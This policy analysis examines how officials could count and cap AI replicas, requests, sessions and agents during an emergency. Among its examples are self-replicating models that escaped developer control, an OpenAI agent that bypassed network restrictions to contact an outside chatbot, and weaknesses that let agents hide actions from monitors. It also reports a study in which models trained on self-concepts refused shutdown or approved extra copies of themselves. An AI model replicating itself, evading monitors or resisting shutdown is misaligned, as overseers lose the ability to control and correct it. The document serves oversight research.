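The fixed part is close to the 9 milliseconds that a replica of this size takes to read its weights. The table uses this formula with the number of requests in flight held at 800.

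| Replicas | Requests per batch | Tokens per second, each request | Total tokens per second | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 160 | 35 | 28,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 267 | 25 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 305 | 23 | 13,800 | 190 |
| 1 | 305 | 23 | 6,900 | 495 |

The official would have to remove seven out of ten replicas to halve the output. Even that might not be quite enough. Slower requests stay in flight longer, so the batches would grow beyond the sizes in the table and total output would fall somewhat less.

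### When the cache memory runs out

The batch stops growing at 305 because the replica has no room for more caches. Tan and colleagues express the limit as

largest batch = min(*B*, *M* / *L*),

where *B* is the operator's own maximum, *M* is the number of tokens that fit in cache memory and *L* is the average context length. The 500 gigabytes left on each hypothetical replica hold about 1.5 million tokens, or 305 contexts of 5,000 tokens.

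Further requests wait in a queue. Each running request's cache grows with every token generated, so the memory can fill up partway through an answer, and the server then has to interrupt a request. In *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), a simulation based on the vLLM server interrupts the most recently admitted request. The server either saves that request's cache in ordinary memory or discards it and later recomputes it from the text. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) describes how this can become a cycle in which the server repeatedly moves or rebuilds the same cache and the request makes little progress.

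None of this ends an agent, because its harness still has the text and can wait for its turn unless a time limit expires. In the example, a cap below three replicas therefore makes the agents take turns but doesn't reduce their number.

Agents with long contexts reach the memory limit much sooner. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median request contained about 70,000 tokens of input. A hypothetical replica could hold only 21 contexts of that length, so even without a cap, 10 replicas would have a long queue. But some newer models need far less memory. The DeepSeek-type model in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) uses 70 kilobytes per token, about a fifth of what the 70-billion-weight model needs, so the same 500 gigabytes would hold about 100 of these contexts. The same reduction in replicas could therefore leave one company's agents almost unaffected and force another's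 to wait most of the time.

### What happened when one company used fewer replicas

Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, came close to testing a replica cap, although its aim was to save money. Tan and colleagues changed how a cluster of over 1,000 GPUs assigned requests so that each replica handled more of them. They then compared six days under the new method with six matching days under the old one.

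The average number of replicas fell by 34.7%, and by 54.2% at weekends. Each replica ran 2.3 times as many requests at once, and users waited 66.4% longer for the first token. Typical writing speed stayed within the company's target. Multiplying the averages suggests that total requests in flight rose by about half, because each request took longer. An official who ordered a one-third cut in replicas might see the same results.

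Some of the reduction may reflect lighter demand. Each replica handled 36.8% more requests per unit of time, which implies that the cluster as a whole handled roughly a tenth fewer requests than before. There was also plenty of spare capacity to remove. Over one day of production traffic, Tan and colleagues found a median of only 0.76 requests running per replica. A company that already fills its replicas would lose more output from the same cut.

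Output also depends on the software that assigns requests to replicas. In a separate test with 16 replicas and identical traffic, the replicas completed over 99.9% of requests under three assignment methods, but only 24% under a fourth that ignored existing caches. A company under a cap could recover part of the lost output by improving its software.

A replica cap does little against most of the dangers of many hosted agents. Agents that share a message board can still use it, and a fault in the weights still affects all of them. The cap does reduce total work, though by a smaller proportion than it reduces replicas, and it gives human reviewers some extra time because the agents write more slowly.

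### Copies outside the developer's control

The replica is a much better unit when someone has stolen the weights, or when a model has copied itself to other machines. The developer then has no gateway where it can refuse requests and no list of agents. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that responders can't contain a self-replicating model at any single point and must disable every copy. Each copy in their experiments had its own weights and could run without the original.

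Researchers who test for self-replication mostly count a copy as successful only if it runs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) requires a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. The new copy must be able to accept instructions, so copying the files is not enough. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also requires a new working replica, on a managed cluster of the kind companies use for ordinary services. An inspector who only counted replicas on such a cluster might not be able to tell a copy made by an agent from one that the operator's software launched to handle more traffic.

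*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades self-replication by level, also begins with a separate, running copy, but it counts copying a local file as a simple form of self-replication. Air and colleagues note that RepliBench, another 2025 test, scores the necessary skills separately and never checks whether a model can combine them. A high score therefore doesn't mean any copy exists.

Air and colleagues count a copy once it answers requests. They report separately whether it can make another copy, which is a stricter test. Their definition of a copy includes the weights, the serving software and the harness, so it covers somewhat more than a bare replica. The Claude and GPT models in their experiments had no access to their own weights and instead copied those of Qwen, an open model. An official counting copies of Claude would have found none from those runs, even though Claude had created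 working copies of Qwen.

For this danger the permitted number is presumably zero, so responders use the count to see how much of the outbreak remains. They also need to establish what has escaped. If an agent has moved only its harness to another machine and still sends requests to the developer, no loaded copy has escaped, and the developer can stop the agent by closing its account. The count's main weakness is that it includes only the copies responders have found. The smaller models that Air and colleagues tested needed one GPU, and the largest needed two, so a copy could be hard to find among ordinary workloads.

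### Limits on chips owned

A limit on how many accelerators someone may own is a coarser version of a replica cap. Some people who want to halt AI research would forbid individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such a limit puts a ceiling on the number of copies, because

number of copies ≤ total accelerator memory / memory needed for one copy.

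Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. They could hold four uncompressed copies of a 70-billion-weight model, with a little room for caches, or 16 copies compressed to half a byte per weight. The largest models might not fit.

Counting chips instead of replicas closes the loophole of ever larger replicas, because a company can't make eight chips count as one by connecting them. In both of Huawei's peak tests, output was about 2,400 tokens per second per chip, although one engine had more than twice as many chips as the other. Chip count and output are much less closely related across different models. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, two models each received about 9% of requests, but one typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs.

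An ownership limit is poorly suited to an emergency because people can rent chips they don't own, and officials can't change who owns thousands of chips in an afternoon, so the limit would have to be in place beforehand. It would also become less effective over time, because as developers make smaller models more capable, the same eight chips could run more copies of an equally capable model.

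## Requests in flight and open sessions

A limit on "concurrent sessions" could apply to either requests in flight or open contexts, although it might seem closer to what people do with a model than a limit on replicas does. The hypothetical deployment has 800 requests in flight and 4,000 open contexts. An order capping concurrent sessions at 1,000 would change nothing if the company counted requests, but the company would have to close three-quarters of the contexts if it counted those.

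### Little's law

The number of requests in flight depends on how quickly requests arrive and how long each one takes:

*L* = λ*W*

Here *L* is the average number of requests in flight, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per second, and *W* is the average time in seconds that a request spends in the system, including any wait in a queue. Engineers call the formula Little's law. It holds for long-run averages, whatever the arrival pattern, as long as requests don't pile up without limit. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) reviews how people have used the law in the fifty years since Little published a proof.

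Suppose the average answer in the hypothetical deployment is 200 tokens long. At 50 tokens per second, it takes 4 seconds, so at 200 requests per second, 200 × 4 = 800 requests are in flight at a time. If each answer took 8 seconds, the same rate would put 1,600 in flight.

These figures are close to real ones. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median answer was 188 tokens long, and the median single-request task took 4 seconds. But one in a hundred of those tasks took 138 seconds or more, and a few very long requests can raise the average a lot.

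A limit on requests per minute therefore doesn't fix the number in flight. A limit of 12,000 per minute, or 200 per second, allows 800 in flight if each takes 4 seconds and 120,000 if each takes ten minutes, provided the company has the hardware. A cap on requests in flight doesn't fix the rate either. A cap of 800 allows 200 requests per second if each takes 4 seconds and 800 per second if each takes 1 second, so faster chips would let more work through the same cap. In AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*, a guide to an Amazon service that runs short programs on demand, 100 half-second requests per second and 200 quarter-second requests per second each result in 50 in flight.

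Little's law also gives only an average, whereas a cap limits the peak. A customer who sent a whole minute's allowance in one burst would briefly have 12,000 requests in flight. Companies can prevent this by enforcing the rate limit over shorter intervals. Anthropic, for example, warns customers that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second.

### What AI companies limit now

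AI companies already limit how much each customer can use their models, but they limit different things. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits* cover requests and tokens over a period of time, and Google does the same for ordinary calls to its Gemini models. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* and the *Rate limits* of DeepInfra, which hosts models for others, cap concurrent requests, meaning the number in progress at once. Kimi, a Chinese model service, uses both kinds of limit. For live voice and video, *Limits and specs* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists a cap on concurrent sessions.

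| Service | Limit on rate | Limit on number at once |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary requests | Requests and tokens per minute | None listed |
| Anthropic, managed agents | 300 calls per minute to create agents, sessions and similar objects | None listed |
| OpenAI, ordinary requests | Requests and tokens per minute or day | None listed |
| Google, ordinary requests | Requests per minute and day, input tokens per minute | None listed |
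| Firebase, live conversations | Tokens per minute | 1,000 sessions per project |
| DeepSeek | None listed | 500 or 2,500 requests per account, depending on the model |
| DeepInfra, public models | None listed | 200 requests per model for each account |
| Kimi, second-lowest tier | 200 requests and 2 million tokens per minute | 50 requests |

Kimi's customers can reach either limit first, depending on how long their requests last. At 200 requests per minute, or 3.3 per second, a customer has 50 in flight when requests last 15 seconds on average. The rate limit applies first if requests are shorter, and the concurrency cap does if they are longer, such as those of an agent that reasons at length.

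Similarly, a limit on how fast customers can create sessions doesn't directly limit how many are open at once. If a customer started managed-agent sessions at Anthropic's limit of 300 calls per minute, and each session stayed open for a day, 432,000 would be open at once.

An emergency order could borrow DeepSeek's definition almost unchanged. A request counts from the moment the customer sends it until the response is complete, including time spent waiting, which can last up to ten minutes before the server drops it. The service rejects requests above the limit with an error. This cap is fairly new, since Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, wrote that DeepSeek was the only company he had seen offering a hosted language model without rate limits.

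Each limit in the table applies to a single customer. A thousand DeepSeek accounts with 500 requests each could have half a million in flight, so an official who wanted to limit the whole model would need a single count across all customers. Some traffic also falls outside the usual limits. DeepInfra normally exempts customers who rent dedicated GPUs, and a company's own staff might not use the public gateway.

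### When a session ends

Unlike a request, a session has no clear end. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,037 sessions from one day's use of a coding agent. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or a tool. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. During a pause, the service kept the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs commands, so the session could resume where it stopped.

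Chang and colleagues argue that services need a "waiting" state in addition to "running" and "finished". They want to free memory, but an official could use the same distinction to require separate counts of running and waiting sessions.

The number of open sessions depends heavily on when the operator counts an idle one as over. Suppose people and agents in the hypothetical deployment open two new sessions per second, and each stays open for an average of 2,000 seconds (about half an hour). By Little's law, an average of 4,000 sessions are open at once. If the company kept each one open for another eight hours in case its user came back, the count would rise to 61,600, even if usage stayed the same.

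No cut-off is obviously right. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median time from the start of one task to the start of the user's next task in the same session was 82 seconds, but 1% of these gaps were longer than eight hours. Two inspectors could choose different cut-offs and get different totals, so the unit is measurable only if the order sets the cut-off.

Even a precise count of sessions would be a poor measure of activity. Over two weeks, 14.3% of the sessions on that platform produced 86% of the generated text. A company that had to close sessions would presumably start with the least active ones, so it could close many of them and lose little output.

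### Cases that are hard to count

| Case | Requests in flight | Open sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A chat left open overnight | 0 | 1 |
| An agent waiting an hour for a tool | 0 | 1 |
| One request for 20 alternative answers | 1 | 1 |
| One context in which the model plays several workers | 1 | 1 |
| A conversation that the client resends with each request | 1 during an answer, otherwise 0 | The service may not know |
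| A batch job of 100,000 requests | 100,000 if waiting requests count | Unclear |

The sleeping user's chat and the waiting agent get the same numbers, but the agent's tool could be a program that scans a network for weaknesses. *TAO* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents, points out that tools run outside the inference service, so a cap on requests would not interrupt the scan. Long waits for tools are common. In five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues tested, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model did.

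One request can also involve a lot of work. Some services let a customer ask for several alternative answers to one prompt, and the replica generates them at the same time, so a request for 20 answers produces about 20 times as much text. OpenAI advises customers who have reached their limit on requests per minute to put several tasks into each request. A gateway can account for this by counting the answers being generated instead of the requests.

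A model that plays several workers in one context is less of a problem. Suppose it writes the parts of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer in turn. It counts as one instance by either measure, which seems right because the three characters share a single stream of 50 tokens per second and can't write at the same time.

When the client resends the whole conversation with every request, the service may have no session to count. It could try to link requests that begin with the same text, since the median request on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied had 98.1% of its input already in the cache. But unrelated users of one application may share the same long opening instructions, and an agent's harness sometimes replaces its history with a summary, which could make the old session look like a new one. Chang and colleagues found 3,170 of these replacements in one day, and 99% of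 them shortened the context by more than 70%. After the service closes a session, the client can also continue it by sending the saved text again.

Batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the answers later, raise the question of whether waiting requests count. Anthropic lets customers on its highest standard tier queue up to 500,000 batch requests. If all of these counted as in flight, one customer could exceed any plausible cap before the model had started on most of them. OpenAI limits queued input tokens instead. Google allows 100 concurrent batch requests, with input files of up to 2 gigabytes. Its business platform, Google Cloud, has no predefined quota for Gemini batch jobs.

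In an emergency it probably makes sense to count batch requests only while a replica is working on them, and to pause the queue before anything else because no user is waiting. But batch work can be harmful, since somebody who wanted to write a million fraudulent messages might well use a batch job.

### Halving the requests in flight

A gateway can exactly enforce a cap on requests in flight. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a gate that keeps a count *A* of active requests and admits a new one only while *A* is below the maximum, *C*. When the operator lowers *C*, requests already running finish normally, and the gate holds new ones until the count falls below the new limit. In the hypothetical deployment, where 200 requests finish every second, reducing the count from 800 to 400 would take two or three seconds.

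This cap would cut total output by about 36% rather than half. With 400 requests spread over 10 replicas, each batch would shrink from 80 to 40, and by the earlier formula for step time, each request would speed up from 50 to about 64 tokens per second. Total output would therefore fall from 40,000 to about 25,500 tokens per second. To halve output exactly, the official could also cut the replicas from 10 to 5. Each remaining replica would then have its original batch of 80 and its original speed, for a total of 20,000 tokens per second.

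All 1,000 agents could keep running under the cap. Before the cap, each agent spends half its time waiting for the model and each request takes 4 seconds, so the agent sends one about every 8 seconds. This is close to the median of 8.3 seconds that Zheng and colleagues found between requests when an agent was working through tool calls by itself. If the cap cut requests from agents and people by the same share, each agent would send one every 12 to 13 seconds. That slowdown would probably have delayed the attack on Hugging Face but not prevented it.

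An operator could instead apply the limit to whole agents. *CONCUR* (2026) describes a controller that lets a limited number of agents send requests and pauses the rest without discarding their state. This limits how many agents make progress at once, but it requires the controller to match each request to its agent.

### The case for a crude cap

A gateway counts a request for a recipe and a step in a cyberattack as one request each. Suppose 50 of the 800 requests in flight come from agents attacking another company. A cap of 400 that affects everyone equally would remove 25 of those requests and 375 harmless ones.

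A concurrency cap may shut out people more than agents, and agents could take a growing share of the places. Software can retry a refused request automatically, as OpenAI's official client libraries do in many cases, while a person who sees the same error twice may give up. OpenAI discourages constant retrying by counting failed requests towards its per-minute limit, but a plain concurrency cap has no such penalty.

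The main argument for a crude cap is that nobody has to judge what each request is for. In the first hours of an incident, the company may not know which agents are involved. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators needed days to work this out. The company can impose a cap on everything within seconds and lift it just as quickly, and an agent can't avoid it by describing its work as innocent. This argument is strong for the first few hours, but it weakens as the company learns enough to suspend particular accounts and as the disruption to everyone else adds up.

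If demand stayed at 200 requests per second, the deployment could complete only about 128 of them and would have to refuse the other 72, or more than 4,000 every minute. Some of those might come from hospitals or emergency services.

Reserving capacity for certain users would reduce the harm. AWS lets customers of its service for running programs reserve part of their limit for critical programs. A customer with a limit of 1,000 simultaneous requests might reserve 400 for each of two programs, leaving 200 for everything else. Neither of those two programs could then exceed 400.

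The hypothetical deployment could leave its chats unchanged and limit agents to 100 requests in flight instead of 500. People would get their answers slightly faster, while the agents would complete about 34 requests per second instead of 125. But the gateway would have to distinguish agents from people, which requires some of the judgement that a crude cap avoids, and anyone running agents would have a reason to disguise their requests as chats.

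## Persistent agents

To limit agents separately from chats, a company has to define what counts as one agent. The obvious unit is a run of the agent loop, meaning one harness working on one task, with its memory and tools, over as many model calls as the task takes. The run begins when somebody gives the harness a task and ends when the harness finishes the task, stops without finishing it, or is no longer allowed to continue. The run counts as one agent throughout, even while a tool is running or the loop is waiting for a reply, when a count of requests in flight would miss it.

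Counting persistent agents is attractive because agents usually need many steps to do serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and added monitoring of an agent's trajectory, its full sequence of steps.

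An agent can also outlive the model it runs on. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, divide a long-lived agent into a lasting part and a replaceable part:

lasting part = (identity, memory, body)

replaceable part = (model, harness, machine)

An agent's identity includes its name and commitments, and its "body" is its set of actions, policies and procedures. On this account, an agent can change its model and still be the same agent, which is awkward for an instance cap that limits copies of a particular model.

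### Three things called an agent

People also use the word "agent" for things that aren't running.

| Meaning | What exists | How the number falls |
|---|---|---|
| Saved configuration | Stored instructions, a choice of model and a list of tools | Someone deletes the configuration |
| Registered identity | A name or account that other systems recognise | Someone revokes the account |
| Run in progress | A harness pursuing a task | The task ends or someone stops the run |

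The number of agents depends on whether "agent" means a saved configuration or a run of one. Suppose a bank saves one configuration for checking invoices, gives it one account and starts 500 runs every morning. While those runs are active, the bank has one agent under the first meaning and 500 under the second. Another bank with 40 saved configurations that nobody is using has either 40 agents or none. In Anthropic's service for managed agents, customers create "agents" and "sessions" as separate objects, and "agent" seems to mean something closer to a configuration.

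An order to halve the number of agents would have little effect if a company could comply by deleting configurations, because runs that had already loaded their instructions could continue. Revoking an account would stop a run from using anything that required that login, but the run's harness could keep calling the model. A cap should count runs in progress, because only they can act.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

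Anthropic has published an agent count that seems to measure runs. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A cap requires a count taken at one moment, like this one, rather than a total over several days, like the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face investigation.

However, Mint's account does not define an agent. It leaves open whether 30,000 is an average or a peak, whether an agent counts while it waits for a person, and whether an agent that starts nine others counts as one or ten. The figure also excludes Anthropic's other internal platforms and the agents its customers run.

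The number of agents running at once also doesn't determine how many runs took place. By Little's law, 30,000 agents at once could mean 30,000 new runs a day lasting a day each, or 4.3 million a day lasting ten minutes each.

Anthropic's monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Zheng and colleagues found a much shorter median gap of 8.3 seconds between an agent's requests. The comparison is loose, because rare long waits have little effect on a median and Anthropic may count several steps as one decision. Still, it suggests that many of the 30,000 agents were waiting at any given moment, in which case a count of requests in flight would have been much lower than 30,000.

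Anthropic could probably enforce a cap on this platform. The company said that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 decisions over the month. A similar check could block every action by an agent above the cap.

Other published figures are even harder to convert into a number of runs. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. One session can include several tasks, and the study doesn't indicate how many sessions were open at once. Another Anthropic study measured agent use by tool calls, close to half of which were for software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The number of tool calls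 doesn't show how many agents were running, because a single agent can make anywhere from one call to ten thousand.

### When the customer runs the harness

Anthropic can count agents on its own platform, but this would be much harder when customers run the harness on their own computers, where the task, the memory and the tools all stay. Anthropic then receives a separate request for each step, usually with the history so far and a description of the available tools. It can't see what the harness does between requests and may not learn when the task ends.

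The same traffic could come from very different numbers of agents. Suppose a customer sends 12,000 requests in an hour:

| Time between requests from one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| 8.3 seconds | 28 |
| 80 seconds | 267 |
| 1 hour | 12,000 |

Linking requests whose contexts overlap would narrow this range, but it is no more reliable here than for counting sessions. One agent that uses several short contexts would look like several agents, and a customer could alternate an agent's steps between two providers so that neither sees the whole run. An honest customer could report the number of agents, but the provider couldn't confirm it from the traffic.

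A list of tools in a request is a useful sign of an agent but not proof, since an ordinary chat service may also offer web search. A customer could also hide an agent by describing the tools in ordinary prose and having its own software extract the commands from the answer.

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

OpenAI has restricted its agents based on what a run can do, without counting them. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume.

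The company drew the line more widely after 20 September, when an agent in an offline search exercise bypassed the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The quoted statement does not list the tools. On a plain reading, a run uses tools whenever software acts on the model's output, whether by searching a file, running a program or sending a message.

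| What the model does | Inside the July line? | Inside the September line? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from text alone | No | No |
| Searches stored documents, with no internet connection | Apparently not | Yes |
| Runs code in a sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Browses live websites | Yes | Yes |

A rule covering all tools makes sense given what had gone wrong, because it works even if nobody knows what a particular tool can reach. OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet, and a rule covering only internet-capable tools depends on the same assumption.

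But the September line would cover a chat in which the model makes a single search as well as an agent that works for a month. A pause permits neither, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them, but a cap of 10,000 agents would need to separate them, or such chats would use up places meant for agents.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that on 1 October it resumed internal inference and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The quoted sentence does not mention evaluation. The phrase "internal inference" suggests that the pause on tools had not applied to customers. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

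Agents in training can again use browsers, code environments and software that operates a computer, but only without a live internet connection. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that only authorised agents may communicate with one another.

OpenAI also decides which activity to monitor based on tool use. After the company concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it began requiring monitoring for all Astra inference involving tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring increased the computing power needed for that inference by an estimated 20%. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). None of these measures limits the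 number of agents.

### When it is still the same agent

An inspector can count the agents running now without deciding whether they are the same ones that were running yesterday. Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish whether one mind spans several conversations or machines at the same time from whether it lasts through a whole conversation. A cap mostly raises questions about how many agents are running at one time. Whether an agent is still the same one matters when an order exempts agents that were already running, limits how long each may run, or has to deal with agents that stop and resume.

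*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) lists changes that an AI system might or might not survive, such as a move to new hardware, an interruption or a switch of model. Simple rules can deal with most of these changes for the purposes of a cap.

| Event | Rule | Change in the number running |
|---|---|---|
| The harness replaces a long context with a summary | Same run | None |
| The run moves to another machine and stops on the first | Same run | None |
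| The harness switches to another model | Same run | One fewer for the old model, one more for the new |
| The run sleeps for a week | It gives up its place and needs a new one before waking | One fewer, then one more |
| Someone copies the memory and starts a second run | Two runs | One more |

An agent must count as the same run after a summary because summaries are so common. If an order stopped every agent after 24 hours, and each summary counted as creating a new agent, most long-running agents could restart the clock without interrupting their work.

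Switching models is harder to deal with. An agent that changes from one company's model to another's keeps its task and memory, so it remains just as dangerous if the new model is equally capable, but it no longer counts toward a cap on the old one. Officials worried about a defect in the old model's weights should welcome the switch, but limiting the number of agents at work requires a cap that covers every capable model.

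A sleeping run can do nothing unless a program it started is still running. If sleeping runs counted toward the cap, it could fill up with runs that are only files on a disk. If they didn't count and could wake freely, a company could keep 10,000 asleep and wake them all at once. Requiring each run to get a free place under the cap before it wakes solves both problems, but only where the operator controls the harness.

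A cap can't rely on counting identities, because memory can be copied. Zhao and Zhao put 32 sets of questions to each agent, starting a new conversation each time and reloading the same stored identity and memory. By their standard, all 32 conversations were with the same agent. They held the conversations one after another, but an operator could open all 32 at once and still have only one identity.

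An inspector can't safely rely on what agents call themselves. Zhao and Zhao gave each of 16 invented identities to three versions of GPT-5.6, making 48 agents. When they asked directly for the agent's name, all 48 answers included it. When they asked for a four-sentence self-description, only 14 answers included the name, while 39 included the label of the agent's software body. The gap is large, though Zhao and Zhao took only one answer to each question and the models all came from one company.

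### What philosophers count

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what an AI individual could be, because they want to know where a mind would be if there is one. Beckmann and Butlin review the main arguments, some of which also apply to a cap on AI copies.

Chalmers rejects the model itself. He argues that a model is an abstract function that could exist without running anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one character. His first reason applies to a cap, which shouldn't count weights that nobody is using. Inconsistent behaviour doesn't prevent counting, since an official can count agents whatever their character.

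Conversations move between machines and share them, and these objections to the physical instance apply almost unchanged to a cap. Derek Shiller concludes that starting with a physical system and looking for a mind in it is unpromising. He thinks it is better to start with the pattern of activity that would make up a mind and use that to determine which hardware belongs to it. An official could likewise decide which activity to limit and then find the machines that carry it out.

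That approach leads to the virtual instance, which covers a single conversation. A virtual instance ends if the service switches models midway, so Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues through the switch. Threads also suit a cap better, for a similar reason. If the cap counted virtual instances, a company could present one long activity as several short ones. Neither unit is quite an agent, since an agent can keep several contexts or start again with a new one.

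Chalmers also says that a conversational partner should do the processing itself, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and form a single system. A unit for a cap must do the processing and persist to some degree. Its beliefs don't need to be coherent or sincere, since an agent with muddled beliefs can still break into a server.

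Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation in the way a mind would have to, and thinks the lasting partner the user seems to have is an illusion. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his argument, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass through the model's layers to the next, and that is far too little for a lasting mind. He thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are single passes and physical implementations of the model.

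Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored keys and values carry much more information than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They take this as support for the virtual instance over the thread, even when a conversation changes models.

A cap doesn't depend on whether a transcript is enough to sustain a mind, because an agent can continue an attack from one either way. When a harness replaces a long history with a summary, the agent no longer uses the keys and values for the old text and carries on from a page or two of notes.

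Christopher Register asks which AI systems could be moral patients, meaning beings that can be benefited or harmed. He looks for coherent desires, because without them there seem to be no interests to harm. Whether agents are moral patients doesn't affect how to count them, but it could affect how a company reduces their number. If ending a run might harm something, pausing the run and saving its state would be safer than deleting it.

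Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the characters that a model adopts. In the first, the individual is a stretch of a single conversation in which the model keeps the same persona. In the second, it is all such stretches across every conversation with that model. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits, and training a model on a task as narrow as writing insecure code can make it adopt a broadly malicious persona. Beckmann and Butlin regard both candidates as promising but not established.

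Under the wider persona view, 1,000 agents with the same character would count as one individual, which makes the view useless for a headcount. A shared persona could help an official judge which agents are likely to fail together, but it would be difficult to detect from the outside. Loi, who asks what people recognise when they call writing "so Claude", points out that another model or a human can imitate Claude's manner and that Claude can follow instructions to write without it.

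Officials can decide how to count instances before philosophers agree. Beckmann and Butlin cite an argument by Jones and colleagues that the right level for counting language models can vary with the context. A way of counting that suits a cap could therefore be wrong for questions about welfare.

### What models treat as themselves

A model's idea of what it is could affect how it responds to a cap. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five open models to identify as their weights, their current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers, screened to exclude any preference, intention or value judgement.

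They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose what should happen. In one, a maintainer proposed to end the thing a model identified with, for example by deleting every copy of its weights. In another, the maintainer would shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. In a third, the proposal was to make an extra copy that would not help with the task.

| What the model identified with | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Approved an extra copy of itself |
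|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | n/a | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 45% |

None of these situations involved a cap, but the answers suggest how models might respond to one. A cap ends some runs and lets others continue. A model that identifies with its weights would lose nothing it regards as itself, so it might accept a cap more readily than a complete shutdown. But such models were also over three times as likely as the original models to approve a pointless extra copy, which a cap is meant to prevent.

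Models that identified with their running process were much less keen on copies, though still somewhat keener than the originals. But they usually refused to give way even to an identical copy, and an agent with this self-image would presumably be the least willing to have its own run stopped. So neither self-image would make a cap easy to impose.

The original models regarded an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Developers can apparently change this quite easily through training, and may do so by accident. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's specification for its models rules out self-preservation as a goal in itself but doesn't define the "self". Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a character but leaves open how that character relates to the underlying network. Loi reports that Douglas and colleagues experimented with six possible self-images, including all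 the running copies as a group and the model combined with its surrounding software.

These results are tentative because Hao and Ho trained each version once, on a small set of artificial examples, and the models only picked options in imagined situations. The models had no tools and no way to copy themselves or resist anything. How a model describes itself may also have little influence on what it does during a long task.

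The results give operators a reason not to let agents enforce a cap on themselves. If each agent were ordered to stop when too many copies of it were running, the outcome would depend on what the agent regarded as a copy. A model that considered its copies to be itself might count one agent where an inspector would count a thousand.

### Halving the number of agents

Suppose an official orders the hypothetical deployment to stop 500 of its 1,000 agents. If half of the remaining 500 are waiting for the model at any moment, as before, agents have 250 requests in progress instead of 500. People still have 300, so the total falls from 800 to 550. By the earlier formula for step time, the model then generates about 58 tokens per second for each request, up from 50.

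| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for agents | 25,000 | 14,500 |
| Tokens per second for people | 15,000 | 17,400 |
| Total | 40,000 | 31,900 |

Capping agents reduces their output by 42% and gives people slightly faster answers. Halving the replicas instead leaves every agent running and slows everyone down. If the danger comes from agents, a cap on them targets it much better than a cap on replicas or requests does.

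It can be this precise only if the company knows which agents exist, which isn't guaranteed even on its own systems. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. An agent that can hide its actions might also be able to hide a run.

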